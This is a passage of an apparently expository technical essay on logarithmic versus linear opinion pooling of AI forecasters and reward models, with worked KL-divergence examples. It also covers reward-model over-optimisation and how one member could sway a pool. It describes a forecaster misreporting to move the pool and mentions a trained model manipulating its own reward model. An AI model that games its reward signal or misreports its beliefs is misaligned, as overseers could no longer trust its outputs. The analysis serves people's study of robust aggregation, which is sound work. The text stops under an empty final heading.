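# Logarithmic opinion pooling of reward models and AI forecasters, and how far it resists exploitation by a single model

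## Pools, reward models and three kinds of exploitation

Logarithmic opinion pooling combines several probability forecasts into one. It takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that the forecasts give to each outcome, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Statisticians developed the rule for panels of human experts. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to language models and to reward models, the learned scoring functions that developers use to train and steer AI systems. The pool looks like a fair compromise because no other distribution is closer to the forecasts on weighted average, as measured by KL divergence (defined below). This property doesn't establish whether one bad model can control the result, which may depend on how the model is bad.

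*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) opens with a typical case. A meteorologist has to advise the governor of Florida on hurricane preparations. The governor needs one probability, but the available models give 10%, 25% and 70%.

### Probability models, log-odds and KL divergence

A probability model gives every possible outcome a number between zero and one, and the numbers sum to one. The outcomes may be the two answers to a yes/no question or all the texts a language model could write. The models in a pool are its members. Each member i has a non-negative weight w_i, which expresses how much the person running the pool trusts it, and the weights sum to one.

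For a yes/no question with probability p, the odds are p/(1−p) and the log-odds are log(p/(1−p)), using natural logarithms throughout. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, 0.2 has −1.39, and 0.001 has −6.91. The log-odds scale stretches both ends of the probability scale without limit. The step from 0.2 to 0.001 is smaller in probability than the step from 0.5 to 0.2, but about four times as long in log-odds.

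The log score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If it rains, a forecast of 0.5 for rain scores −0.69 and a forecast of 0.2 scores −1.61. A forecast of zero scores minus infinity. Suppose now that outcomes really follow a distribution Q, and someone forecasts P instead. The log score this person loses on average, compared with forecasting Q, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

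KL(Q||P) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of Q(x) × log( Q(x) / P(x) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If an event has probability 0.5 under Q and 0.2 under P, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8), or 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223.

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Swapping the two distributions in this example changes the result only slightly, to 0.193. But if P is 0.001, KL(Q||P) is 2.76 and KL(P||Q) is 0.69. If P is zero, KL(Q||P) is infinite, because Q assigns positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P, while KL(P||Q) is still only 0.69. Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, showed that the gap between the two directions shrinks faster than the divergence itself as two models approach each other. Direction therefore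 matters most when a member is far from the rest, as a faulty member is quite likely to be.

### Two ways of averaging

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities. The logarithmic pool is their weighted geometric mean, divided by its total. For m members and any outcome x:

Linear pool: P(x) = w_1 × P_1(x) + … + w_m × P_m(x)

Logarithmic pool: P(x) = P_1(x)^(w_1) × … × P_m(x)^(w_m) / c

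The normalising constant c is the sum of the numerator over all outcomes. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (1999) present both rules and call them the most common and best-studied opinion pools.

For equally weighted forecasts of 0.2 and 0.5, the linear pool is 0.35. For the logarithmic pool, the geometric mean is √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.316 for "yes" and √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.632 for "no". These add up to c = 0.949, and dividing 0.316 by 0.949 gives one third. On a yes/no question, the logarithmic pool always averages log-odds, which is a faster way to get the same answer. Here the average of −1.39 and 0 is −0.69, which means odds of one to two. The Florida forecasts come to 35% under the linear pool and about 31% under the logarithmic one.

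Rescaling has a larger effect when there are more than two outcomes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) pools (60%, 36%, 4%) with (75%, 5%, 20%) and gets (75%, 15%, 10%). A linear pool would give (67.5%, 20.5%, 12%). The two members roughly agree on the first outcome and disagree sharply on the others. Disagreement lowers a geometric mean, so after rescaling the first outcome gets as much probability as the more confident member gave it.

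The logarithmic and linear pools give very different results when one member is extreme. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) pools 0.001 with 0.5 and gets about 0.03, where the linear pool would give 0.25. *Information from coincidences* (2026) states the property behind this behaviour, which is that the logarithmic pool is the unique distribution Q that minimises the weighted average of KL(Q||P_i) over the members. Because Q is the first argument of the divergence, placing probability where a member places almost none incurs a large penalty.

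Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the linear pool to Stone in 1961 "or even Laplace". Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the literature and annotated a bibliography, focusing mostly on consensus among experts. In 1997, Heskes applied the logarithmic pool to ensembles of neural networks. He thought the main difficulty with either pool was choosing the weights, and proposed a way to estimate them from data.

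*Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999) described a close relative of the logarithmic pool. A product of experts multiplies the members' probabilities and rescales, without first raising each one to a fractional power. Two forecasts of 0.9 stay at 0.9 in a logarithmic pool but become about 0.99 in a product. Hinton wanted this sharpness so that each expert could enforce a different constraint. One could give low probability to sentences whose tenses disagree, another to sentences whose subject and verb disagree in number, and the product would give low probability to both kinds. He also trained the experts together, whereas earlier work had looked for ways to weight models already trained separately. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) places both rules in one family for yes/no questions, where the logarithmic pool averages the two log-odds and the product adds them. Averaging is right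 when, for instance, both reports repeat the same evidence.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare pairs of outputs, and training adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict which output people prefer. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is (up to a scale factor) the log-odds that a person prefers one output to the other. Reward scores are therefore already on a logarithmic scale. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) treats both reward models and language models as members of one logarithmic pool.

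Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-K sampling, a language model writes K outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes high-scoring outputs more often. The starting model in either process is called the reference model, and developers often add a KL penalty to discourage the system from moving far from it.

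Either way, the process optimises the score, which only approximates the quality called the gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of what happens as this optimisation continues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Over-optimisation means raising a reward model's score past the point where the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall.

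Simple formulas fit the curves well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model to the optimised one. For best-of-K sampling, the gain in gold reward was close to d × (α − β × d), where α measures the early benefit and β the damage that builds up later. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to K = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to K = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d × (α − β × log d). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and gave no extra gold reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

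Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to test how much the amount of preference data matters. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More data therefore adds protection against exploitation slowly: from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, the square root of the logarithm rises by only 40%. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

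If better data helps so slowly, an obvious next step is to combine several reward models, and Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can soften over-optimisation. The hope is that the members err in different places and their errors cancel. A simple model from Wang and colleagues shows how much this can help. Suppose each member's log-odds for the correct answer to a yes/no question average 1 across questions, with a standard deviation of 1. One member alone is right 84% of the time. Four members with independent errors, pooled with equal weights, are right 98% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four members are right 90% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this past about 92%, because averaging cannot remove the error that the members share.

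### What "exploitation by a single model" can mean

People who worry that one model will exploit a pool may mean different things by it, and the numbers already given behave differently in each case.

A member may be wrong and very confident without anyone intending it, because of a bug, poor training data or a tendency to overconfidence, and the pooling rule turns its confidence into influence. If two members answer 0.5 and a third answers 0.001, the logarithmic pool with equal weights falls to 0.09, while the linear pool stays at 0.33. A member that answers zero forces the logarithmic pool to zero whatever the others report. Heskes acknowledged this veto but thought it a drawback only where the members' probabilities are carelessly estimated, so it remains a problem for anyone who suspects that one member's are. Faulty reward models do more damage the more closely a system follows them.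 Wang and colleagues paired a vision-language model, right on 63.4% of a set of science questions, with an artificial reward that favoured wrong answers at a rate they controlled. When they followed the reward alone, accuracy equalled that of the reward, however low they set it.

A forecaster, human or AI, with a stake in the pooled answer may also deliberately misreport their belief. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.2, the other member reports 0.5, and honest pooling gives one third. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster can move the pool to 0.2 by reporting about 0.06. Under the linear rule they can't, because even a report of zero leaves the pool at 0.25. Even the best-informed member of the group could misreport in this way. Dietrich and List also discuss manipulation, but by outsiders who choose which events go on the agenda or when a piece of evidence comes out. A rule that resists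 those tactics may still be vulnerable to a member who lies.

The remaining threat is an optimiser that searches for outputs on which some member errs. It can succeed even if every member is honest and none is bad on average. Suppose the average score of two reward models has a standard deviation of one point across ordinary outputs, and one of the models overrates one output in a thousand by ten points, for reasons unrelated to quality. The average then overrates that output by five points. On a randomly chosen output, the expected error is only 0.005 points. But a best-of-1,000 search has a 63% chance of including at least one such output, and will usually pick it if it does, because the best of a thousand ordinary outputs scores only a little over three points above the mean.

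Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways such a search can go wrong. If a score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the score is a gain in the gold reward. Such noise wastes effort but cannot make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to outputs outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For instance, a reward model may have learned from its examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. They also describe a worse case, where the model being trained actively manipulates its reward model. The models they used in 2022 were too weak to do this, and they cautioned that their curves might not hold once models could.

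A pool, or a precaution around it, could resist one of these threats and fail against another. Checking members against past outcomes will expose most faulty ones and let the operator cut their weights. This check does little against a forecaster that reports honestly until the question that matters comes up, or against an output that would not have been found without the search.

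## Why the logarithmic pool minimises average KL divergence, and when it exists

The case for the logarithmic pool as a fair compromise rests on one equation. Let Q be any distribution that someone might propose as the combined forecast. Then

w_1 × KL(Q||P_1) + … + w_m × KL(Q||P_m) = KL(Q||pool) − log c

The left side is the weighted average of Q's divergences from the members. The right side is Q's divergence from the logarithmic pool, plus a term that does not depend on Q, because the members and their weights alone determine the normalising constant c.

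### Proving the identity

By the definition of KL divergence, the left side is a sum over all outcomes x of Q(x) times this bracket:

w_1 × log( Q(x)/P_1(x) ) + … + w_m × log( Q(x)/P_m(x) )

The weights sum to one, so the bracket equals log Q(x) minus the weighted average of the members' log probabilities. That average is the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean of their probabilities, which is c times the pool's probability for x. The bracket is therefore log(Q(x)/pool(x)) − log c. Multiplying by Q(x) and summing over outcomes turns the first term into KL(Q||pool). The second term remains −log c because Q sums to one.

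Only KL(Q||pool) depends on the choice of Q. It is zero when Q is the pool and positive for every other distribution. The pool is therefore the unique minimiser, and the minimum average divergence is −log c.

For the equally weighted forecasts of 0.2 and 0.5, c is 0.949 and −log c is 0.0527. The pooled forecast of one third has a divergence of 0.0487 from the first member and 0.0566 from the second, which average to 0.0527. The linear pool, 0.35, has an average of 0.0533, and the excess of 0.0006 equals the linear pool's divergence from the logarithmic pool. Heskes found the same minimiser by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. The identity has the advantage of also giving every alternative's excess over the minimum.

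If outcomes follow Q, KL(Q||P_i) is the log score that member i loses on average by forecasting P_i instead of Q. The logarithmic pool is therefore the hypothetical true distribution under which the members' weighted average loss would be smallest. Assuming that outcomes follow the pool is charitable to the forecasters, and it is as charitable to a faulty member as to a sound one with the same weight.

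### When the pool exists

Everything above assumes that c is positive and finite. When the outcomes can be listed, c is the sum of the geometric means over all outcomes. Each geometric mean is at most the corresponding arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means sum to one, so c is at most one. It equals one only if all members with positive weight agree on every outcome. This makes −log c a natural measure of disagreement, since it is zero when those members are identical and grows as they move apart.

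For continuous quantities, such as a failure rate, the sum becomes an integral. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018) says that people usually assume without proof that the pool can be normalised. It extends an earlier proof for two densities to any finite number. The proof divides every density by the first one, so that c becomes the expected value, under the first member, of a product of ratios raised to their weights. Hölder's inequality bounds this by the product of the separate expected values, each raised to its weight, and none of those exceeds one. This shows that c is finite, but c could still be zero, so the pool also needs the densities to overlap.

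The pool exists only if at least one outcome has positive probability under every member with positive weight. Suppose three models forecast which of A, B and C will happen. The first gives A zero probability, the second gives B zero, and the third gives C zero, and each splits its probability evenly between the other two outcomes. Any two of the models have an outcome in common, but all three together have none. The geometric mean is therefore zero everywhere, so c is zero and the mean can't be rescaled into a distribution. The average divergence is infinite for every Q, because any outcome with positive probability under Q has zero probability under some member. The first two models alone would produce a pool with all its probability on C, but adding the third leaves no pool because it gives C zero probability.

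Language models usually avoid this failure because their final softmax step gives every next word a positive probability. Sampling rules that discard unlikely words set those words' probabilities to zero, which makes the failure possible again. Even when the pool exists, it can favour an outcome to which every member gave a low probability if the members' distributions overlap only slightly.

*ScoreFusion* (2024), which combines generative models through their KL barycentre, derives uniqueness from convexity instead. The average divergence is strictly convex in Q, so it has at most one minimiser. Convexity alone does not guarantee that a minimiser exists, and for A, B and C none does.

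The same result holds for outcomes far more complicated than a list or a number. The general version describes each member by its density relative to a common reference measure R, meaning the factor by which the member makes an outcome more or less likely than R does. The constant c is the average, under R, of the weighted geometric mean of these densities. The choice of R does not affect the pool. Vecer (2026), in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility*, proves the identity in this general form for positive densities and a positive, finite c.

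Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, also prove existence and uniqueness for general probability measures, noting that earlier explicit solutions covered probability mass and density functions. They needed the result for insurance. For each protected characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity, they consider the probability models under which a premium does not respond to that characteristic and find the one closest to the real model. They then merge the resulting models by taking their KL barycentre, constrained to keep expected losses unchanged.

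### Models of whole paths

Some models assign probabilities to entire sequences of events, such as a text or a year of share prices. The identity then applies to whole sequences, and pooling over them can give a different distribution from pooling one step at a time.

Suppose two equally weighted language models each write a two-word text. Both give the opening words A and B a probability of one half. After A, they give the same probabilities for the next word. After B, there are two possible next words, and the models give the first of them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5, for which c is 0.729. Before rescaling, texts that begin with A total 0.5, and texts that begin with B total 0.5 × 0.729, or 0.365. The pool of whole texts therefore begins with A 58% of the time, while a pool calculated word by word would do so 50% of the time. A member can thus make an opening less likely by disagreeing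 with the others about what comes next, without giving the opening itself a lower probability than they do.

Jaimungal and Pesenti (2024), in *Kullback-Leibler Barycentre of Stochastic Processes*, found the same effect in continuous time. Their members are diffusions, which are models of a quantity that moves continuously under a drift (its average rate of change) and a volatility (the size of its random fluctuations). The members agree on volatility and differ on drift. An obvious way to combine them is to average the drifts. The barycentre starts from that average-drift model but reweights each path by exp(−D), where D is the disagreement accumulated along the path. At each moment, D grows at the rate

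½ × weighted average of ( (member's drift − average drift) / volatility )²

This follows from the general identity if R is the average-drift model. In the weighted geometric mean of the densities, the terms proportional to each member's deviation from the average drift cancel, leaving only the squared deviations. The constant c is the average of exp(−D) under the average-drift model, and Jaimungal and Pesenti's minimum value is −log c. They prove that the barycentre exists and is unique under regularity conditions on the drifts and the volatility. Its drift is the average drift plus a correction that steers the process away from states where more disagreement lies ahead. Vecer explains that this steering lowers the average divergence because the divergence is measured under the combined model's own distribution, so making those states less likely reduces their contribution.

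If the gap between the drifts is constant, every path accumulates the same D, so the reweighting has no effect and the average drift is optimal. The disagreement still grows with time. For two equally weighted models of a share price, with drifts of 0% and 10% a year and the same volatility of 20%, −log c is 0.03 after one year and 0.31 after ten.

A logarithmic pool of continuous-path models exists only if the members agree on volatility, because volatility can be calculated from the path itself. The sum of squared changes over shorter and shorter intervals approaches the accumulated variance. After a year, this is 0.04 for a volatility of 20% and 0.09 for a volatility of 30%, and no path can give both. Vecer proves that models with different volatilities are mutually singular, which means that each assigns probability one to a set of paths that has probability zero under the other. Like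 forecasters with no possible outcome in common, they have no logarithmic pool, because the average divergence is infinite for every candidate.

The failure appears gradually as observations become more frequent. With no drift and equal weights, each observation multiplies c by 0.961 for this pair of volatilities, however short the interval between observations. After 252 daily observations, roughly a trading year, c is about 0.00004. Halving the interval doubles the number of observations in the same period, which squares c. A pool of these two models therefore exists for any fixed schedule of observations, but the disagreement between them over a given period grows as observations become more frequent.

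Vecer combines such models by replacing the KL objective with a local cost. In its simplest one-dimensional form, the cost is half the squared gap in drift, divided by the second model's variance, plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared gap in volatility. Vecer describes the scaling and the penalty as modelling choices that the theory does not settle. The resulting compromise is well defined, but it depends on λ as well as on the models being combined.

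### The opposite direction gives the linear pool

Putting the members first in the divergence and the candidate second leads to a different pool. Let L be the linear pool. For any Q,

w_1 × KL(P_1||Q) + … + w_m × KL(P_m||Q) = w_1 × KL(P_1||L) + … + w_m × KL(P_m||L) + KL(L||Q)

The proof splits each log ratio log(P_i/Q) into log(P_i/L) + log(L/Q). Averaging log(L/Q) under each member and then across members by weight is the same as averaging it under L, which gives KL(L||Q). Again, only this term depends on Q, so the linear pool is the unique minimiser. The survey *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) states this as a theorem.

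The linear pool always exists. Vecer notes that the smallest achievable average KL divergence in this direction is at most −(w_1 × log w_1 + … + w_m × log w_m), which is 0.69 for two equally weighted members, however much they disagree. A linear pool of the 20% and 30% volatility models therefore exists, although it is no longer a diffusion whose volatility depends only on the time and the current state. It is equivalent to choosing one of the two volatilities at random at the start and keeping it.

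KL(P_i||Q) is the expected log score that the candidate Q loses, relative to P_i, if outcomes follow member i. If exactly one member is right, and w_i is the probability that it is member i, then the linear pool is the forecast with the smallest expected loss. The logarithmic pool instead minimises the weighted average of KL(Q||P_i), which scores each member as though outcomes followed the candidate. Someone who suspects that only one member is sound, but doesn't know which, is therefore closer to the situation in which the linear pool is optimal.

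We therefore need to justify a direction of KL divergence before we can use "smallest average KL divergence" to choose a pool. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, calls results of this kind "philosophical booster rockets". They extend an independent argument for a particular measure of distance into an argument for a way of aggregating opinions, but they support no conclusion about aggregation on their own.

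Pettigrew also isolates the effect of rescaling by allowing forecasts that do not sum to one. Amira gives a flu pandemic a probability of 0.5 and its absence 0.1, while Benito gives them 0.2 and 0.6. If the candidate pool is the first argument of a generalised KL divergence that accepts such numbers, the minimiser is the plain geometric mean. Dividing by the total then moves this mean to the nearest proper distribution. With a weight of 0.4 for Amira, the pooled probability of a pandemic is 0.496 whether the rescaling happens before or after pooling, whereas the linear pool gives 0.48 if rescaling comes first and 0.44 if it comes last. Logarithmic pooling is therefore convenient for quantities such as exponentiated reward scores, which are not probabilities until they are rescaled.

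### The pool never does worse than the average member

The definition of the pool gives more than a statement about averages. Taking the logarithm of the pool's probability for any outcome x, and reversing the signs, gives

−log pool(x) = weighted average of the members' −log P_i(x) − (−log c)

The log loss, −log P(x), is the log score with its sign reversed, so smaller is better. Whichever outcome occurs, the pool's loss is lower than the members' average loss by exactly −log c. With forecasts of 0.2 and 0.5 for rain, the members' average loss is 1.151 if it rains and the pool's is 1.099. If it stays dry, the losses are 0.458 and 0.405, so the gap is 0.053 in both cases.

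Heskes proved the version that averages over a true distribution, and called the subtracted term the ambiguity. His result generalises an older one about squared error. When several networks predict a number, the squared error of their average prediction equals their average squared error minus the spread of their predictions. This is the special case in which each prediction is the centre of a normal distribution and all the distributions have the same variance, because the logarithmic pool then averages the centres.

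The linear pool never has a larger loss than the members' average either, but its advantage depends on the outcome. In the rain example, the advantage is 0.10 if it rains and 0.03 if it doesn't. The logarithmic pool's advantage is the same for every outcome, so anyone can calculate it before the outcome is known. *Information from coincidences* applies related quantities to language models' next-word forecasts. It uses them, without labelled data, to separate sets of prompts on which the forecasts agree from sets on which they diverge.

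A bad member can make this guarantee almost worthless, because the guarantee is relative to an average that includes the bad member. Suppose two equally weighted forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5, and the event happens. Their losses are 6.91 and 0.69, with an average of 3.80. The logarithmic pool's loss is 3.48, which is below the average but five times the better forecaster's loss. The linear pool's loss is 1.38. The linear pool's loss cannot exceed member i's loss by more than −log w_i, which is 0.69 here, because the pool gives every outcome at least w_i times the probability that member i gave it. The logarithmic pool has no such limit, and if the first forecaster had answered zero, both its loss and the average loss would have been infinite.

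Disagreement is also a poor sign that a pool is working well. Heskes observed that combining helps more when ambiguity is greater, which is true relative to the average member. In the example just given, −log c is 0.316, six times its value in the rain example, but the extreme forecast that raised it raised the average loss by far more.

### How close the pool stays to each member

Setting Q equal to the pool in the original identity makes KL(Q||pool) zero, so the weighted average of the members' own divergences is exactly −log c. None of these divergences can be negative, so no single weighted term can be larger than the total. For each member,

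KL(pool||P_i) ≤ (−log c) / w_i

The pool therefore cannot put much probability where a member with substantial weight puts almost none, unless the members disagree strongly overall. Researchers have also used this property to limit the reproduction of copyrighted material. The bound on the pool's probability is loose for a member with a small weight, and it loosens as a member becomes more extreme, because that raises −log c.

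For the forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5, the limit is 0.63 for both members. The actual divergences are 0.08 from the extreme forecast and 0.56 from the moderate one, so equal weights do not make the pool equally distant from both. The identity limits how far the pool can be from any member, including one that the operator would prefer to ignore.

### Minimising the largest divergence

Someone who dislikes this imbalance might minimise the largest divergence from any member instead of the average. The result is another logarithmic pool, with different weights. For any Q and any set of weights, the largest divergence is at least the weighted average, which is at least −log c. The smallest achievable maximum is therefore at least the highest value of −log c over all weights. *Information from coincidences* proves that the two are equal, so the best weights are those that maximise −log c. Since −log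 c is concave in the weights, any local maximum is also a global maximum. At the solution, every member with positive weight has the same divergence from the pool, and no other member has a larger one.

For forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5, the minimax rule reduces the extreme member's weight from 0.50 to 0.32. The pool rises from 0.03 to 0.10, and both divergences become 0.37. In a larger panel, the same rule can increase the extreme member's weight. If nine members answer 0.5 and one answers 0.001, the logarithmic pool with equal weights is 0.33. The largest divergence does not depend on how many members agree, so the minimax rule raises the dissenter's weight from 0.10 to 0.32 and again gives a pool of 0.10. Because the rule minimises the largest divergence, it moves the pool towards an outlier, and in a panel with one faulty model the outlier may well be the faulty one.

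### An average over reports

The identity holds for any distributions P_1 to P_m that overlap, whether or not they are accurate or honestly reported. If a member misreports, the pool still minimises the average divergence from the reports, but its average divergence from the members' actual beliefs may be far from minimal.

A pooled model can also be close to its members without satisfying the condition that defines each of them. Miao and Pesenti point this out about their own method. Each model they merge makes the premium completely insensitive to one protected characteristic, but the barycentre is only approximately insensitive to each.

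The two forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5 give a logarithmic pool of 0.03 and a linear pool of 0.25. Which pool is the better forecast depends on which member is sound. If the true probability is 0.5, the truth's KL divergence is 1.06 from the logarithmic pool and only 0.14 from the linear pool. If the true probability is 0.001, the divergences are 0.03 and 0.28. The reports, the weights and c are the same in both cases.

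## What logarithmic pooling preserves and what it loses

We cannot tell from the reports alone which pool is the better forecast, so statisticians have also compared pooling rules by their general behaviour. They state a property that a reasonable rule should have, then work out which rules have it. Dietrich and List call this the axiomatic method. It shows that the logarithmic and linear pools have almost opposite strengths.

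### Shared evidence

Suppose everyone on a panel learns the same new fact. Let L(x) be the probability of observing that fact if x is the true outcome. Under Bayes' rule, member i multiplies P_i(x) by L(x) for every x and rescales. A pooling method is externally Bayesian if updating the forecasts and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling them first and then updating.

For the logarithmic pool, the proof takes one line. Leaving out constants that rescaling removes, the pool of the updated forecasts is

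(P_1(x) × L(x))^(w_1) × … × (P_m(x) × L(x))^(w_m) = P_1(x)^(w_1) × … × P_m(x)^(w_m) × L(x)^(w_1 + … + w_m)

If the weights sum to one, the last factor is L(x), so the right side is the original pool updated once. Weights that sum to two would make that factor L(x)², which counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose two equally weighted members forecast rain with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, and new evidence is four times as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't. The evidence multiplies each member's odds by four, which raises the forecasts to 0.5 and 0.8. Their logarithmic pool is two thirds. Pooling first gives one third, and multiplying those odds by four also gives two thirds. The linear pool is 0.65 if the members update first and 0.68 if the update comes last. A product of experts, where every weight is one, gives 0.8 if the members update first and 0.5 if the update comes last.

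In the limiting case, the evidence only rules outcomes out, so L(x) is either zero or one. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out that the logarithmic pool then keeps the ratios between the remaining probabilities. Someone pooling language models can therefore remove forbidden words from every model before pooling, or from the pool afterwards, and get the same result, but only if the list of forbidden words is the same for every model.

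If only member i sees the evidence, the extra factor is L(x)^(w_i). *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* covers the general case, where each member updates on different evidence. With two equally weighted members, evidence that multiplies one member's odds by four multiplies the pool's odds by only two. This dilution is a drawback if the member has learned something the others don't know. It offers some protection if the member invented the evidence, but the member can make the invented evidence arbitrarily strong.

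### Agreement and vetoes

If all members report the same distribution, the logarithmic pool returns that distribution, a property called unanimity. The pool raises each member's probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so identical probabilities are unchanged when the weights sum to one. Because the exponents add, several copies of a model count as one member with their combined weight. Copying a model therefore adds no influence unless the operator gives the copies extra weight.

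Any member with positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, because this makes the geometric mean zero. Later evidence cannot reverse the veto, since zero times L(x) is zero. Under the linear pool, an outcome has zero probability only if every member with positive weight gives it zero.

Whether a veto helps depends on which mistakes are more common or more harmful. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* gives the example of tracking with several sensors, where logarithmic pooling is more sensitive to missed detections and linear pooling to false alarms. A sensor that misses an aircraft can remove it from the logarithmic pool, while a sensor that reports a nonexistent aircraft can add it to the linear pool. A member can also abuse the veto by reporting zero for an outcome to which it actually assigns a positive probability. Most theorems about the logarithmic pool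 don't cover vetoes, because they assume that every member gives every outcome a positive probability.

### Is it the only externally Bayesian rule?

Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool with non-negative weights that sum to one is the only externally Bayesian rule. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* gives a version for strictly positive densities, where the main condition is that the pooled density at x, before rescaling, may depend only on the members' densities at x.

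Without such conditions, more rules are externally Bayesian. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all of them. Dietrich and List explain that the weights may vary with the forecasts, as long as shared evidence never changes them. They regard the extra conditions that force fixed weights as technical and not compelling in themselves. *Information from coincidences* therefore goes too far in calling the logarithmic pool the only externally Bayesian rule.

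The difference matters for a panel with a faulty member. On a yes/no question, shared evidence adds the same amount to every member's log-odds, so the gaps between members stay the same. A rule could therefore reduce the weight of any member far from the others, or take the median log-odds, and still be externally Bayesian. For forecasts of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001, the median is 0.5, and evidence that multiplies the odds by four raises it to 0.8 whether members update before or after pooling. The same evidence raises the equally weighted logarithmic pool from 0.09 to 0.29. This pool is sensitive to the outlier because its weights are fixed, which external Bayesianity does not require.

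### Dependence on how outcomes are divided

Suppose two equally weighted members give outcomes A, B and C the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The geometric means are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9. Dividing by that sum gives A a pooled probability of 0.556, although both members gave it 0.5. If we merge B and C into a single outcome, "not A", both members report (0.5, 0.5) and the pool gives A 0.5.

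To see where the difference comes from, let G be any group of outcomes. A member's probability for an outcome in G is its probability for the whole group, P_i(G), times its probability for that outcome given that something in G happens. Adding up the geometric means over the group gives

P_1(G)^(w_1) × … × P_m(G)^(w_m) × c_G

where c_G is the normalising constant for the members' forecasts within the group. Merging the outcomes before pooling removes c_G from this expression. Like c, it is at most one, and it equals one only if the members agree on how probability divides within the group. For B and C it is 0.8.

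Dividing a group into finer outcomes therefore leaves its pooled probability unchanged if all members agree on how to split the group's probability among them, and lowers it if they disagree. Suppose two members each give "not A" a probability of 0.5, but one puts 99% of that probability on B and the other puts 99% on C. Then c_G is 0.199, and the pool gives "not A" a probability of only 0.17.

For language models, the division is a design choice. Suppose two chatbots each refuse a certain request half the time, always with the same stock phrase, and otherwise answer in their own words. If an answer involves 20 independent choices of wording, and the chatbots differ on each as much as forecasts of 0.2 and 0.5 do, c_G is 0.949^20, or about 0.35. Pooling whole texts would then raise the refusal rate from 50% to 74%, entirely because the chatbots word their answers differently.

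Pooling one token at a time (a token is the word or word fragment a model writes in one step) avoids most of this effect, as it did for the two-word texts. But the token list also divides up the outcomes, and it may list two spellings of the same word separately. An operator who cares about the models' answers and not their phrasing should group texts by meaning and add up each model's probabilities within each group before pooling.

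Minimising average KL divergence does not determine how to divide up the possible outcomes. Pettigrew gives an example with two epidemiologists who forecast whether the next flu pandemic will come in 2019, in 2020 or in neither year. Their probabilities are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With equal weights, the logarithmic pool over the three outcomes gives 0.743 for a pandemic in one of the two years. Adding "2019 or 2020" as a fourth proposition, with its own term in the divergence, changes the minimising probability to 0.728. Pooling only the forecasts for the combined proposition, 0.5 and 0.9, gives 0.75. Linear pooling gives 0.7 in all three cases.

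The logarithmic pool does better than the linear pool at keeping events independent. Pennock and Wellman take two members who both regard events A and B as independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.5, and the other gives A 0.8 and B 0.6. The logarithmic pool keeps A and B independent. The linear pool gives a probability of 0.365 that both happen, slightly more than the 0.358 that independence would imply.

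The logarithmic pool can still make A and B dependent if a further event C depends on both. The members may disagree about C more after some combinations of A and B than after others. The pool then lowers the probability of the combinations that produce more disagreement, for the same reason that it lowered the probability of "not A" above. Pennock and Wellman prove a narrower guarantee that covers all the events in a model at once. If every member considers an event independent of some of the others once all the rest are known, the pool preserves that independence.

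### What the linear pool keeps instead

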